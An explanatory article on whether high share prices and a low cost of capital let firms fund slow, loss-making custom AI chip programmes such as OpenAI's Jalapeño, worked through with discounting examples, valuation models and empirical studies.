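# How share prices and the cost of capital fund loss-making AI chip programmes

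## What is the claim, and what does a custom AI chip programme involve?

A company can fund a long project from its profits, by borrowing, or by selling new shares. Selling shares looks more attractive when investors will pay more for each one. Investors and commentators therefore often argue that a high share price gives a technology firm cheap money, which lets it fund a hardware project that loses money for years.

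Custom AI chips are a natural test of that claim. A custom AI chip is a processor that a firm designs for its own AI work instead of buying a general-purpose one from a supplier such as Nvidia, which dominates the market. Tesla's Dojo computer and the planned Terafab chip factory, both from Elon Musk's companies, are well-known examples. But most large AI developers now have their own chip or want one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to set up its own chip design effort, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

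### Shares, bonds and the price of money

A share is part-ownership of a firm. Its holder has a claim on whatever is left after the firm has paid everyone else, and the firm never has to return the purchase price. A bond is a tradable loan. The firm must pay interest along the way and repay the loan on a set date, whether or not its projects work. This difference matters for a project with no income for several years, because lenders usually want their interest in the meantime, while shareholders can wait.

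A firm's valuation is the market price of all its shares, which analysts often express as a multiple of its earnings or assets. A firm with 100 million shares at $10 each has a valuation of $1 billion. To raise $100 million by selling shares at that price, it has to sell 10 million new ones, which reduces the existing shareholders' portion of the firm from 100% to about 91%. This reduction is called dilution. If the shares had traded at $50, the firm could have raised the same sum by selling 2 million new shares, and the existing shareholders would have kept about 98%.

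The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the return that the new shareholders expect. The return shareholders expect from holding the share is the firm's cost of equity, which the firm has to estimate because nobody bills it for that amount. The cost of capital is the yearly return that shareholders and lenders together require, and analysts compute it as a weighted average. For example, a firm with 80% of its funding from shareholders who expect 10%, and 20% from lenders who charge 5%, has a cost of capital of 9%, or slightly less after the tax relief on interest.

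The cost of capital enters a decision through discounting. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because its owner could have earned a return in the meantime. At 10% a year, $100 due in five years is worth 100 ÷ 1.10⁵ = $62 now. Hommel, Landier and Thesmar (2025), in *Corporate Valuation*, give the textbook formula for a whole stream of payments:

PV = Σ E(CFₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here PV is the present value, E(CFₜ) is the cash the project is expected to bring in during year t, and r is its cost of capital. Net present value is PV minus what the project costs today. If receiving the $100 in five years requires spending $70 now, the net present value at 10% is −$8. At 5%, the same $100 is worth $78 today, so the net present value is $8. The lower rate alone makes the project worth funding, which is the mechanism behind the claim.

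But managers do not have to apply that rate. They approve projects against a hurdle rate, the lowest expected return they will accept. In a simple textbook case the hurdle rate equals the cost of capital, but in practice the two are only loosely linked. Hommel and colleagues cite work by Niels Gormsen and Kilian Huber, who collected both numbers from managers' remarks on earnings calls and found that the perceived cost of capital accounts for only about 17% of the variation in hurdle rates. A lower cost of capital therefore helps a chip team only if managers lower the hurdle rate too.

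### From architecture to the next generation

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, shows in unusual detail how a programme proceeds. It is an inference chip, which runs finished AI models for users rather than training new ones. OpenAI designed it (OpenAI, 2026). Broadcom, a chip company, turned the design into a product that could be manufactured and supplied the networking. Celestica worked on the circuit boards and racks, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the chip.

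Engineers start with the architecture, deciding what the chip should do well and how to arrange its processing cores, memory and connections. Jalapeño's designers gave each group of cores its own nearby slice of memory to reduce the time and energy needed to move data. They also decided that every chip should handle both reading a user's prompt and generating the reply, because the balance between those tasks keeps changing. Such choices depend on guesses about what AI models will look like years later.

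Design and verification come next. Engineers describe the circuits in code, convert the code into a physical layout, and run simulations to catch errors before manufacturing. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* found that verification takes up roughly half of project time and that most projects run behind schedule. The study surveyed 604 participants, 320 of whom work on chips with fixed circuits and the rest on reprogrammable ones.

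The next step is tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory for its first production. A typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a chip, according to the Reuters reporting summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*. A firm can pay considerably more to get the chip sooner.

The first version of a chip usually needs repair. In a Siemens EDA survey, only 5% of fixed-circuit respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was fit for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells verification software and so has an interest in the problem, and the survey does not isolate a cause for the drop. Even so, a budget that covers only one tape-out is optimistic. A new round can also improve a chip that already works. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos,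 2026), written after a visit to OpenAI's laboratory, reports that a second version of Jalapeño was in the factory by August 2026, with about 25% more performance per watt than the first.

Software takes up much of the remaining effort. Nvidia's hardware comes with mature programming tools, but the owner of a new chip starts with very little. Each family of AI models needs its own kernels, the programs that carry out the heavy calculations, and some of Jalapeño's run to about 3,000 lines. AI has begun to reduce this work. OpenAI used its own coding models to bring three open-weight models that were not in the chip's original production plan to high performance within two months, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

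The chip begins to justify its cost in volume production, when spending also rises sharply. In August, OpenAI planned to start deployment by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expected output to rise gradually through 2027, with most of it towards the end of that year. Gardizy reported in *OpenAI's AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag* that OpenAI and Broadcom had announced enough chips to draw 10 gigawatts of power without having worked out how OpenAI would pay for them. Funding does not guarantee manufacturing capacity either. TSMC's executives have repeatedly said that demand exceeds what they can make, according to Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026).

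Design spending does not stop when the first chip ships, because work on the next generation is already under way. In August 2026, before the first Jalapeño had entered service, OpenAI described its second generation as deep in development and its third as taking shape. The next version is due in 2028, with new ones every year after that, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Herald Business.

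How long a programme takes depends on when one starts counting. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the hiring of the team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Both are faster than usual. Tom's Hardware says designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes 18 months to two years, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for a high-performance chip on an advanced process. Even on OpenAI's schedule, most of the output comes more than three years after the first salaries are paid. A team that needed two or three years to reach tape-out, and then as long as OpenAI to reach volume production, would wait four or five years.

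### Designing a chip and building a factory

Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources cited in *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (Cherney and Seetharaman, 2026). The money pays for skilled engineers and for ensuring the manufacturing process has no defects. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* repeats an earlier Reuters estimate of up to $500 million for a single version of a chip, which the surrounding software and hardware could double.

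The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) gave a more detailed estimate of $725 million for a fairly large chip on a 2-nanometre process, which is more advanced than the one Jalapeño uses. Software accounted for about $314 million and verification for $154 million, together almost two-thirds of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The estimate should be treated with some caution because it applies to a company with no earlier designs to reuse, as TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes, and Broadcom, for one, reuses a great deal between customers. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) attributed the same figure to supply-chain sources, but this is more likely a repetition of the IBS estimate than independent confirmation. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor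 research firm, thinks well-known estimates of design cost are far too high, though it was referring to those from IDC and McKinsey, not IBS. A reasonable working range is half a billion dollars for one version and perhaps a billion with associated costs.

"Making its own chips" can mean that a company only designs them, or that it also builds a factory, which is far more expensive. TechSpot gives a cost of $28 billion for a plant that can process 50,000 silicon wafers a month on a 2-nanometre process, roughly 40 to 55 times the cost of a design. A large, profitable company can pay for a design out of a single year's budget, but a leading-edge factory would strain almost any company's finances, so most owners of custom chips don't have one. OpenAI considered building a factory but dropped the idea because of the cost and long timeline, and focused on design instead, according to Fortune (2024),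 citing Reuters.

### Where the payoff comes from

A custom chip programme only incurs costs until its chips run in data centres. After that, the financial benefit is mostly money the firm no longer pays a supplier. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, which means it kept about $75 of every $100 in sales after the direct cost of the goods. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a manufacturing cost of $6,400 per chip, compared with reported prices of $30,000 to $40,000, a margin of about 80%. Epoch AI excludes research and development from that cost, and notes that Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on the complete systems that bring in most of its revenue.

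A firm with its own chip cannot keep all of that gap. Memory makes up nearly half of the B200's manufacturing cost, and the logic die, which does the computing, makes up less than 15%. The firm still has to buy the same sort of memory and packaging for a custom chip, and it also pays its design partner. OpenAI has exchanged Nvidia's margin for Broadcom's, which Shan and colleagues call lower but still high.

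Whether the remaining saving justifies designing a custom chip depends on how many chips the buyer needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each custom chip saves $10,000 compared with the Nvidia product it replaces. Before any discounting, a $500 million design then pays for itself after 50,000 chips, and a $1 billion programme after 100,000. OpenAI's next target for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts, and a system of 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, so the target is equivalent to about 80,000 chips. A buyer that needs only 5,000 chips would save $50 million, which is less than the cost of either design.

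The saving also depends on what Nvidia is selling by the time the custom chip arrives. OpenAI measured 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt on Jalapeño than on systems from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, a real gain for a company short of electricity. Shan and colleagues think the fairer comparison is with the newer Rubin, which was already starting to ship. They found that Jalapeño and Rubin delivered almost the same output per dollar, though the Rubin results included a speed-up technique that Jalapeño was not yet using. They also judge that the much older chip programmes at Meta and Microsoft have yet to succeed, though neither company is short of money.

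A custom chip programme can also give a company more bargaining power. Having a credible alternative strengthens its position when it negotiates with Nvidia, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told Axios. Most programmes do not sell chips to outsiders. Google and Amazon, whose chips Anthropic uses, are the main exceptions. Axios reports that OpenAI has no plans to offer Jalapeño to others. A programme without outside customers brings in no revenue, and even a successful one appears in the accounts only as lower costs than the company would otherwise have had, so shareholders can see the spending far more easily than the return.

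Accounting rules sharpen that contrast. Under US rules, a firm generally deducts research and development from profit in the year it does the work. It deducts capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as factories and servers, gradually over the asset's useful life, through a yearly charge called depreciation. A firm that spends $500 million evenly over two years on a chip design reports $250 million less profit in each year. If it spends the same amount on servers with a five-year life, profit falls by $100 million a year. The cash is gone just as early in either case, and a present-value calculation is based on cash flows, so Hommel and colleagues add depreciation back to profit and subtract capital expenditure when the firm spends it. But shareholders who watch reported earnings will see the cost of the chip design sooner than that of the servers.

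## Does a high share price mean that capital is cheap?

A firm with a high share price can raise a lot of money by selling a small stake, but whether that money is cheap depends on the return the buyers eventually get. Buyers may pay a high price because they expect fast growth, because they will accept a low return, or because they have overestimated the growth. If the growth they expect arrives, the firm's capital is no cheaper than before. Capital is cheap if buyers accept a low return or overestimate growth, though in the second case some investors lose money.

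### From the price to the return

Textbooks usually show the link with a share whose dividend, the cash that a firm pays out on each share, grows at the same rate for ever. Let D be next year's dividend, g its yearly growth and r the return that shareholders require. Next year's dividend is worth D ÷ (1 + r) today. The one after that will be D × (1 + g) and is two years away, so its present value is D × (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)². The price P is the sum of all such terms:

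P = D ÷ (1 + r) + D(1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)² + D(1 + g)² ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it times (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r). If r is greater than g, the terms shrink and the sum is finite. Multiplying the whole series by (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r) reproduces it without its first term, so subtracting the new series from the old one leaves only that first term:

P × [1 − (1 + g) ÷ (1 + r)] = D ÷ (1 + r)

The bracket equals (r − g) ÷ (1 + r). Cancelling 1 + r on both sides gives P = D ÷ (r − g), and solving for r gives the cost of equity:

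r = D ÷ P + g

The cost of equity is next year's dividend divided by the share price, plus the growth rate. For example, an investor who pays 100 for a share with a dividend of 1 and growth of 9% collects the dividend after a year, sells the share for 109 and earns 10%.

A high share price does not necessarily mean that capital is cheap. A higher price lowers D ÷ P, but if the price rose because growth prospects improved, g has risen too. The two changes can cancel exactly, leaving the cost of equity unchanged.

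No firm grows at a constant rate for ever, and one that grew at 9% would eventually outgrow the economy. Many technology firms also pay no dividend for years. Analysts therefore forecast the early years separately and apply the formula only to the distant future. In both versions, r is the discount rate that makes the present value of the expected payments equal to today's price. The simple version shows well how sensitive prices are to expected growth. With a required return of 10%, growth of 8.5% supports a price of 67 per 1 of dividend, growth of 9% supports 100, and growth of 9.5% supports 200.

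### Three ways to reach a price of 100

Suppose three firms each trade at 100 times next year's dividend.

| | Genuine growth | Low required return | Mistaken growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that investors expect | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Growth that arrives | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Return that investors think they will earn | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Return that the actual dividends provide | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Price per 1 of next year's dividend | 100 | 100 | 100 |

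The firm with genuine growth does not have cheap capital. If a slower-growing firm grows at 5% and its shareholders also require 10%, the formula gives a share price of 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = 20. The faster-growing firm's shares cost five times as much relative to the dividend, but both firms have a cost of equity of 10%, so a chip project that earns 8% would destroy value at either firm.

A share price can instead be high because investors require a low return. They may accept 6% because they think the share is safe, or because few other investments pay more. A project of the same risk that returns 8% is then worth funding. People who say that a high share price makes capital cheap usually mean this case, though they may not have checked that it applies.

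When investors overestimate growth, they want a 10% return and believe that a price of 100 will give it to them. An investor who wanted the same return but knew that growth would be 5% would pay only 20. A shareholder who buys at 100 and holds for ever earns 6%, the 1% dividend yield plus 5% growth. If other investors notice the mistake after ten years, the price would then be about 33, and the shareholder would have lost roughly 8% a year even after counting dividends, while the firm would keep the 100 it was paid.

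A high price-to-earnings ratio therefore doesn't show by itself that a firm's capital is cheap. If each of the three firms pays out half its earnings as dividends, each trades at 50 times next year's earnings. Investors' growth forecasts would distinguish the firm with the low required return from the other two. But they imply a required return of 10% for both of those, whether the forecast growth is genuine or mistaken. Investors can tell those two apart only years later, from the dividends paid.

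### What to expect from an overvalued share

Overvaluation lowers the cost of equity by an amount that one can calculate. The economist Jeremy Stein (1996), in *Rational Capital Budgeting in an Irrational World*, considers a firm that will produce a single cash flow, F. Investors overestimate it by a fraction d, so they expect F × (1 + d). They want a return of k, and they therefore pay

P = F(1 + d) ÷ (1 + k)

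An observer with an unbiased forecast expects the share to bring in only F. The return that this observer expects is F ÷ P − 1, which works out as

(1 + k) ÷ (1 + d) − 1

Here k is the return investors think they will get and d is their over-optimism. When d is zero, the expected return equals k. With k at 10% and d at 30%, the expected return is 1.10 ÷ 1.30 − 1, or about −15%.

That figure applies if the whole mistake is corrected within a year. If the correction takes ten years, investors still think they are earning 10% a year, but the 30% excess disappears gradually, and the cost of equity is 1.10 ÷ 1.30^(1/10) − 1, or about 7.2% a year. So a share price that is 30% too high lowers a ten-year cost of equity by less than three percentage points. A price at double the right level would lower it to 2.6%.

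How long the overpricing lasts matters as much as its size. If the same 30% overpricing disappears in five years, about as long as a slow chip programme takes to reach volume production, the cost of capital is 4.4% a year. If it takes twenty years, the cost is 8.6%. When the correction is fast, the firm has sold its shares shortly before the price fell, and the money it raised stays cheap. But a firm that must raise more money in year three would much prefer a slow correction.

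In Stein's model, an inflated share price also has a smaller effect on k itself. Investors in the model judge a share's risk by how strongly its percentage return moves with the market. When the price is inflated, the same swings in cash are a smaller percentage of it, so the share looks a little safer and investors accept a slightly lower k.

This reasoning depends on knowing d. In the basic model, the firm's managers know it because their forecasts are unbiased. Stein later relaxes that assumption and lets outside investors know some things that managers don't. A sensible manager then gives the market's forecast some weight and concludes that the shares are less overvalued than the internal plan alone would suggest.

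### Dilution and subsidy

Dilution is a poor substitute for the cost of capital, though arguments about expensive shares often use it because it is easy to observe. Suppose two firms each raise $20 billion by selling new shares. A firm valued at $1.5 trillion gives the buyers a 1.3% stake (20 ÷ 1,520), while a firm valued at $50 billion gives them 29% (20 ÷ 70).

If both share prices are fair, selling new shares transfers no value between existing and new shareholders. The large firm's existing shareholders owned all of a firm worth $1,500 billion and now own 98.7% of one worth $1,520 billion, so their stake is still worth $1,500 billion. At the smaller firm, they own 71% of $70 billion, which is the $50 billion they started with. The percentage given up depends only on the size of the sum raised relative to the firm's value. Two firms valued at $1,500 billion would each give up 1.3% to raise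 $20 billion, even if one traded at 15 times its earnings and the other at 300.

Dilution matters to people who want to keep control. A founder with 20% of the votes would still have 19.7% after the large firm's sale, but only 14.3% after the small firm's. This is an advantage of being large, but it doesn't affect the return that the new shareholders expect.

A share sale creates a subsidy when the shares are mispriced. Suppose the firm valued at $1.5 trillion is really worth $1 trillion. After the sale it is worth $1,020 billion, including the new cash, and the buyers own 1.3% of it. They have paid $20 billion for shares worth $13.4 billion, so the existing shareholders gain $6.6 billion. If the firm were really worth $2 trillion, dilution would still be 1.3%, but the buyers' shares would be worth $26.6 billion and the existing shareholders would lose $6.6 billion.

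Stein writes the gain to existing shareholders as E × (1 − P*/P), where E is the amount raised and P* is the correct price. Here it gives $6.7 billion. The small difference arises because his formula leaves out the buyers' claim on the cash they just put in.

The decision to sell overpriced shares is separate from the decision about how to use the money. Stein points out that the firm can use the proceeds to pay down debt or hold them as cash, and his advice about hurdle rates depends on this. The possible outcomes for the firm that is really worth $1 trillion are shown below, in billions of dollars.

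| Use of the $20 billion | Value of the firm afterwards | Value of the buyers' shares | Gain to existing shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills | 1,020 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| A project worth 15 | 1,015 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| A project worth 13.3 | 1,013.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| A project worth nothing | 1,000 | 13.2 | −13.2 |

Much of the confusion about expensive shares comes from crediting the project with a gain that came from the share sale, as the second row shows. The firm has spent $20 billion on something worth $15 billion, yet its existing shareholders are $1.6 billion better off than before. They gained $6.6 billion from the share sale and lost nearly $5 billion of it on the project, so they would have done better if the firm had bought Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. The buyers of the new shares lose about $6.6 billion whatever the firm does with the money,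 because they own so little of the firm that existing shareholders bear 98.7% of any waste.

Two complications reduce the gain in practice. First, news of a share sale tends to push the price down, since investors suspect that managers sell when the price is high. If the price fell by 3% before the sale, the gain would shrink from $6.6 billion to $6.2 billion. Stein allows for such losses, but cites studies from the mid-1990s in which the market reacted far too little to news of a sale to remove the advantage. Second, the buyers may already be shareholders. Someone who owns 1% of the firm and buys 1% of the new issue gains nothing overall, because their loss on the new shares cancels their gain on the old ones.

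Equipment remains even when the investors who paid for it lose money. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that the usual choice between "fundamentals" and "bubble" leaves out an important possibility, in which investors overrate AI firms for a while, high prices speed up investment, and the capital remains after prices fall. In his model of a whole economy, the boom has a lasting effect only if the correction comes after firms have installed enough capital. Workers then get higher wages, and the investors who financed the boom bear the loss. The model shows how this could happen, but doesn't establish that AI firms are overvalued today.

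### How often is an expensive firm cheap to fund?

Between 1963 and 2020, high prices relative to earnings on US common shares were mostly followed by lower returns, rather than by faster earnings growth. In *The return of return dominance*, Delao, Han and Myers (2025) sorted these shares into groups, from cheap to expensive, and followed each group's earnings and returns for up to fifteen years. More than 75% of the differences in price-to-earnings ratios showed up as differences in later returns, and less than 25% as differences in earnings growth. If growth had explained most of the differences, expensive shares would have returned about as much as the others. A separate analysis of individual firms gave similar results.

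This evidence supports the popular claim more than the theory alone does. On average, firms with high price-to-earnings ratios have raised equity on good terms, since the people who bought their shares earned less than they would have elsewhere. But this is an average over thousands of firms and six decades, and individual firms can be exceptions, such as one whose earnings grow enough to justify its share price.

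Delao and colleagues find that a high share price carries little information about further profit growth. This seems to conflict with older research by Cohen, Polk and Vuolteenaho, who found in 2003 that firms with high prices relative to the book value of their assets tend to be very profitable later. Delao and colleagues confirm that pattern, but they conclude that those firms are profitable later because they are already very profitable when investors pay the high price.

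Low later returns could mean that investors knowingly accepted less, or that they made a mistake. *The Cross-section of Subjective Expectations* (Delao, Han and Myers, 2026) tried to separate the two using professional forecasts of earnings and share prices from 1999 to 2020. Over four years, expectations of faster earnings growth accounted for 43.3% of the differences in price-to-earnings ratios, but actual growth accounted for only 9.9%. Expectations of lower returns accounted for 12.7%, while actual lower returns accounted for 32.0%. Forecasters correctly expected expensive firms to grow faster and return less, but they greatly overestimated the extra growth and underestimated how much lower the returns would be.

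Four years is too short to explain the whole of a share price, so Delao and colleagues use a model to extend the estimates to all future years. Lower expected returns then account for about 34% of the differences in price-to-earnings ratios, errors about growth for about 51%, and growth that actually occurs for roughly 15%. These three parts correspond closely to the three columns of the first table. The split depends on the model and on the assumption that forecasters think like the investors who set prices, but the gap between forecast and actual growth appears in the four-year data without the model.

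Forecasters are also slow to correct these errors. When a firm's earnings fall 10% short of expectations, they first cut their estimates of its future earnings by only a little over 1%, then by about another 1% in each following year. They seem to treat most shortfalls as temporary. A firm whose growth investors overrate may therefore have years to sell shares, which is a long time even for a chip programme.

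### Firms whose worth lies in future investments

Forecasting errors are likely to be largest where there is least evidence. An investment option is an opportunity to invest later, without an obligation to do so. For example, a company with a working AI chip can build a second generation if demand is strong and stop if it is weak. Such options make up much of the value of a young technology business, and ordinary discounting values them poorly because the cash flows and their risk depend on decisions that managers have not yet made.

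*Misvaluation of Investment Options* (Lyandres, Matveyev and Zhdanov, 2017) tests whether investors correctly price firms' options to invest. It opens with Elon Musk's remark in December 2014 that Tesla's valuation was "more than we have any right to deserve". In the paper's model, demand for a firm's product fluctuates at random, and the firm buys more capital whenever demand passes a threshold. The firm's value is the sum of what its existing assets will earn and what its later expansions are worth.

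They applied the model to US listed firms from 1980 to 2014. Each month they fitted it to every industry using the previous year's market values. They then divided each firm's actual market value by the model's value and counted the firm as overvalued if the ratio was above one. They sorted the firms into ten groups by this ratio and tracked how the shares performed afterwards.

In the following month, the most undervalued tenth returned 1.05% more than safe government debt on average, and the most overvalued tenth only 0.15% more. Adjusted for differences in risk, the gap was 10% to 17% a year, varying with the method. It depended heavily on investment options. The gap was 9.4% to 16.9% a year among the third of firms in the industries with the most options, but was not statistically significant among the third in the industries with the fewest. Without investment options in the model, the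 overall gap was not significant either.

The gap of 10 to 17 percentage points overstates how much overvaluation lowers a firm's cost of equity, because it compares the two extremes of the market and so partly reflects unusually high returns at undervalued firms. It also describes a single month, scaled up to a year. Over three or twelve months, the gap falls to roughly 4% to 8% a year, and the typical firm in the most overvalued tenth moves two or three groups towards the middle within a year. By this measure, the opportunity to sell overvalued shares is much briefer than the persistent forecasts suggest, so a firm would need to sell promptly.

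*Does the Market Correctly Value Investment Options?* (Lyandres, Matveyev and Zhdanov, 2020), the later version of the study, adds that overvalued firms are more likely to issue shares and undervalued firms are more likely to buy them back. It also stresses that firms with valuable investment options are as likely to be undervalued as overvalued. An ambitious chip programme therefore does not guarantee cheap equity, and some firms with good programmes will pay too much for it.

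The study's main weakness is that a gap between a firm's market value and the model's estimate may come from errors in the model rather than misvaluation. Lyandres and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two directly, but argue that a gap caused by model error should not predict returns. Guojun Chen (2017) was not fully convinced. In a conference discussion of the paper, also titled *Misvaluation of Investment Options*, he pointed out that within an industry the measure depends essentially on a firm's profitability and its market value relative to its capital, both of which were already known to predict returns. He also asked whether the measure might reflect some kind of risk.

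Another reason for care is that the model cannot handle firms with negative operating profits, which excludes 22% of the observations and more than 80% of those in biotechnology. The sample would therefore include a profitable company with a chip programme but not a start-up whose only business is designing a loss-making chip. The most mispriced firms also tend to be small, young and thinly traded, so the results are less informative about a firm worth a trillion dollars.

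### The case for low risk

Many economists would say that, if the market is efficient, expensive shares have low expected returns because they carry little risk, not because investors keep making the same mistake. Stein attributes this view to Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, and illustrates it with a chemical company whose shares trade at a high price relative to book value. On this view, the high price is a sign that chemical plants are a safe investment, so the company should accept a low return on its next one. The rival view is that investors are too excited about chemicals and the plant is as risky as ever.

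In this theory, AI shares can be safe even though their prices swing widely, because safety depends on when a share pays off. An investment that does well when the rest of its owner's life goes badly works like insurance, and people accept low returns on insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Andrew Chen, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but cuts ordinary households' income so much that their consumption falls by a quarter. At the same time, the proportion of dividends that comes from AI firms jumps from 15% to 32%. Households cannot buy the privately held part of the AI industry, so they bid up the AI shares they can buy. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares trade at about twice the price of other shares relative to their dividends.

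In the constant-growth formula, a rise in the share price from 25 to 50 times the dividend cuts D ÷ P from 4% to 2%. If growth is unchanged, the cost of equity falls by two percentage points. The calculation depends on assumptions about the leap's size and likelihood that nobody can check yet. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's specification.

The older evidence for the low-risk view is mixed. Stein cited several studies that had found little sign that cheap shares are riskier than expensive ones. Delao and colleagues found that in several well-known models of risk, later returns account for less than 10% of the differences in price-to-earnings ratios, compared with 75% in the data. Models in which firms differ in their exposure to risk for very long periods come closer, and a model in which investors learn slowly about each firm's growth fits best. The forecasts suggest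 that errors about growth explain more of the differences in these ratios than investors' willingness to accept lower returns, though that willingness still plays a substantial part.

Under either explanation, the company can raise equity cheaply by selling shares. Buyers who overrate its growth overpay, which transfers part of their money to the existing shareholders. Those who want protection against being replaced by AI get what they paid for, even if their returns are low, so they aren't subsidising the chips.

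## Why do slow, loss-making projects depend most on the cost of capital?

Cheap capital helps every project, but it helps most when a firm has to spend for years before it gets anything back. Discounting compounds, so a change in the rate has more effect on money due further in the future. If the cost of capital falls from 10% to 7%, a dollar due in two years gains about 6% in present value, while a dollar due in eight years gains 25%.

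### A chip programme and a chip purchase

Suppose a custom chip programme costs $1 billion at the end of each of years 1 to 4, then saves $0.9 billion at the end of each of years 5 to 12. The $0.9 billion is an average that already allows for the chance that the chip fails. At a cost of capital of 10%, the present value of the costs, in billions of dollars, is

1 ÷ 1.10 + 1 ÷ 1.10² + 1 ÷ 1.10³ + 1 ÷ 1.10⁴ = 3.17

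At the end of year 4, the eight remaining savings are worth 0.9 × 5.335 = 4.80, where 5.335 is the sum of 1 ÷ 1.10 through 1 ÷ 1.10⁸. Discounting 4.80 over the first four years gives 4.80 ÷ 1.10⁴ = 3.28. The net present value is 3.28 − 3.17, or +0.11.

The firm could instead spend $1 billion now on ready-made chips and save $0.415 billion a year on rented computing for three years. The table compares the two choices, in billions of dollars. The percentages are net present value divided by the present value of the costs, and all figures are rounded.

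| Cost of capital | Programme: costs | Programme: savings | Programme: net present value | Purchase: net present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.39 | 4.10 | +0.71 (+21%) | +0.09 (+9%) |
| 10% | 3.17 | 3.28 | +0.11 (+3%) | +0.03 (+3%) |
| 13% | 2.97 | 2.65 | −0.33 (−11%) | −0.02 (−2%) |

At a 10% cost of capital, the programme and the purchase are about equally good per dollar spent. Between 7% and 13%, the programme's result changes by about 32 percentage points and the purchase's by about 11. The programme's result changes about three times as much because its wait between spending and saving is three times as long. Its average dollar of cost goes out after 2.5 years and its average dollar of saving comes in after 8.5, a wait of six years, compared with two years for the purchase.

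The programme is this sensitive to the cost of capital because its savings arrive well after its costs. Raising the rate from 7% to 13% cuts the present value of the costs by 12% and that of the savings by 35%. If the savings arrived soon after the costs, the higher rate would shrink both by similar percentages, even though the programme would still make early losses.

A low cost of capital also makes delays easier to bear, which matters because few chips work first time. If the savings start a year late and nothing else changes, the programme's net present value at a 10% cost of capital falls from +$0.11 billion to −$0.19 billion. At 7%, it is still +$0.44 billion even with the delay.

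### What a wrong rate costs a whole firm

Hommel and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much the discount rate matters to a firm with many projects, some quick and some slow, which a single example cannot show. Each year, a firm in their model learns how productive it is, then decides how many workers to hire, how much to borrow and how much capital to have in place the next year. It can sell more only by cutting its price, so each extra machine earns less than the one before.

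They took most of their settings from earlier research. A 1% price rise cuts the firm's sales by 6.7%, capital wears out at 6% a year, and profits are taxed at 33%. Debt cannot exceed 40% of capital, and raising $1 by selling shares costs the firm $1.10. They simulated 100,000 firms at a time, with costs of equity between 5% and 15%. The firms planned using a wrong cost of equity, and the researchers then valued the resulting cash flows at the right one.

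Underestimating the cost of equity by three percentage points reduced a firm's value by about 3.5%. An error that large is plausible, since two common ways of estimating the rate typically differ by about three points. The loss was larger when customers were more sensitive to price, because a firm's best size depends more on the rate when it can expand a lot without cutting its price much.

A loss of 3.5% looks small next to the swings in the chip example, partly because it is an average across everything a firm does and partly because capital in the model starts work after one year, not four. Hommel and colleagues note that using the wrong rate does the most damage through long-term projects. A firm whose cost of capital is 13% but which uses 10% would approve both the chip programme and the chip purchase. It would lose 11% of its discounted outlay on the programme and 2% on the purchase.

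The rate matters less in the simulation when firms face adjustment costs, borrowing limits and the cost of selling shares, which together cut the loss by about half. A firm limited by how much money it can raise invests the same amount whatever rate it uses. For such a firm, a high share price matters mainly because it makes money available.

### When the money dries up

A higher cost of capital mostly stops programmes that have not begun. Once the firm in the example has spent $2 billion over two years, it cannot recover that money by stopping. Two more payments of $1 billion would secure all eight years of savings, so finishing is worthwhile at any cost of capital up to nearly 35%. At that stage, the greater danger is that the firm cannot raise the next $1 billion.

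*Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) defines financing risk as the danger that later investors will refuse to fund a firm's next stage even though the project is as good as before. In the paper's model, a start-up needs a fixed sum for each attempt to clear a technical hurdle. After each attempt, it may fail for good, find a buyer, or need the same sum again. The funding market switches at random between open and shut.

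The model works only if a closed funding market reduces the project's eventual payoff. Otherwise, each attempt would still be worth funding on its own, and investors would have no reason to stop. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume that buyers pay less for a start-up that has no other options. They also mention other possible reasons for a lower payoff, such as nervous staff leaving and customers delaying orders, which seem more relevant to a chip programme inside a large company.

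The example used for the paper's charts shows how much this can matter. Each attempt costs 100 and has a 20% chance of failure, a 50% chance of a sale and a 30% chance of needing another round. A buyer pays 300 in an open market and 100 in a shut one. The market has an 80% chance of staying in the same state into the next round, and investors require a 10% return. The project would be worth 50 if funding were certain. When funding is uncertain, the paper's formulas give the following net present values.

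| How investors provide the money | Market open | Market shut |
|---|---|---|
| One round at a time | +23 | −35 |
| Two rounds promised, with the second cancelled if the project fails | +40 | +30 |
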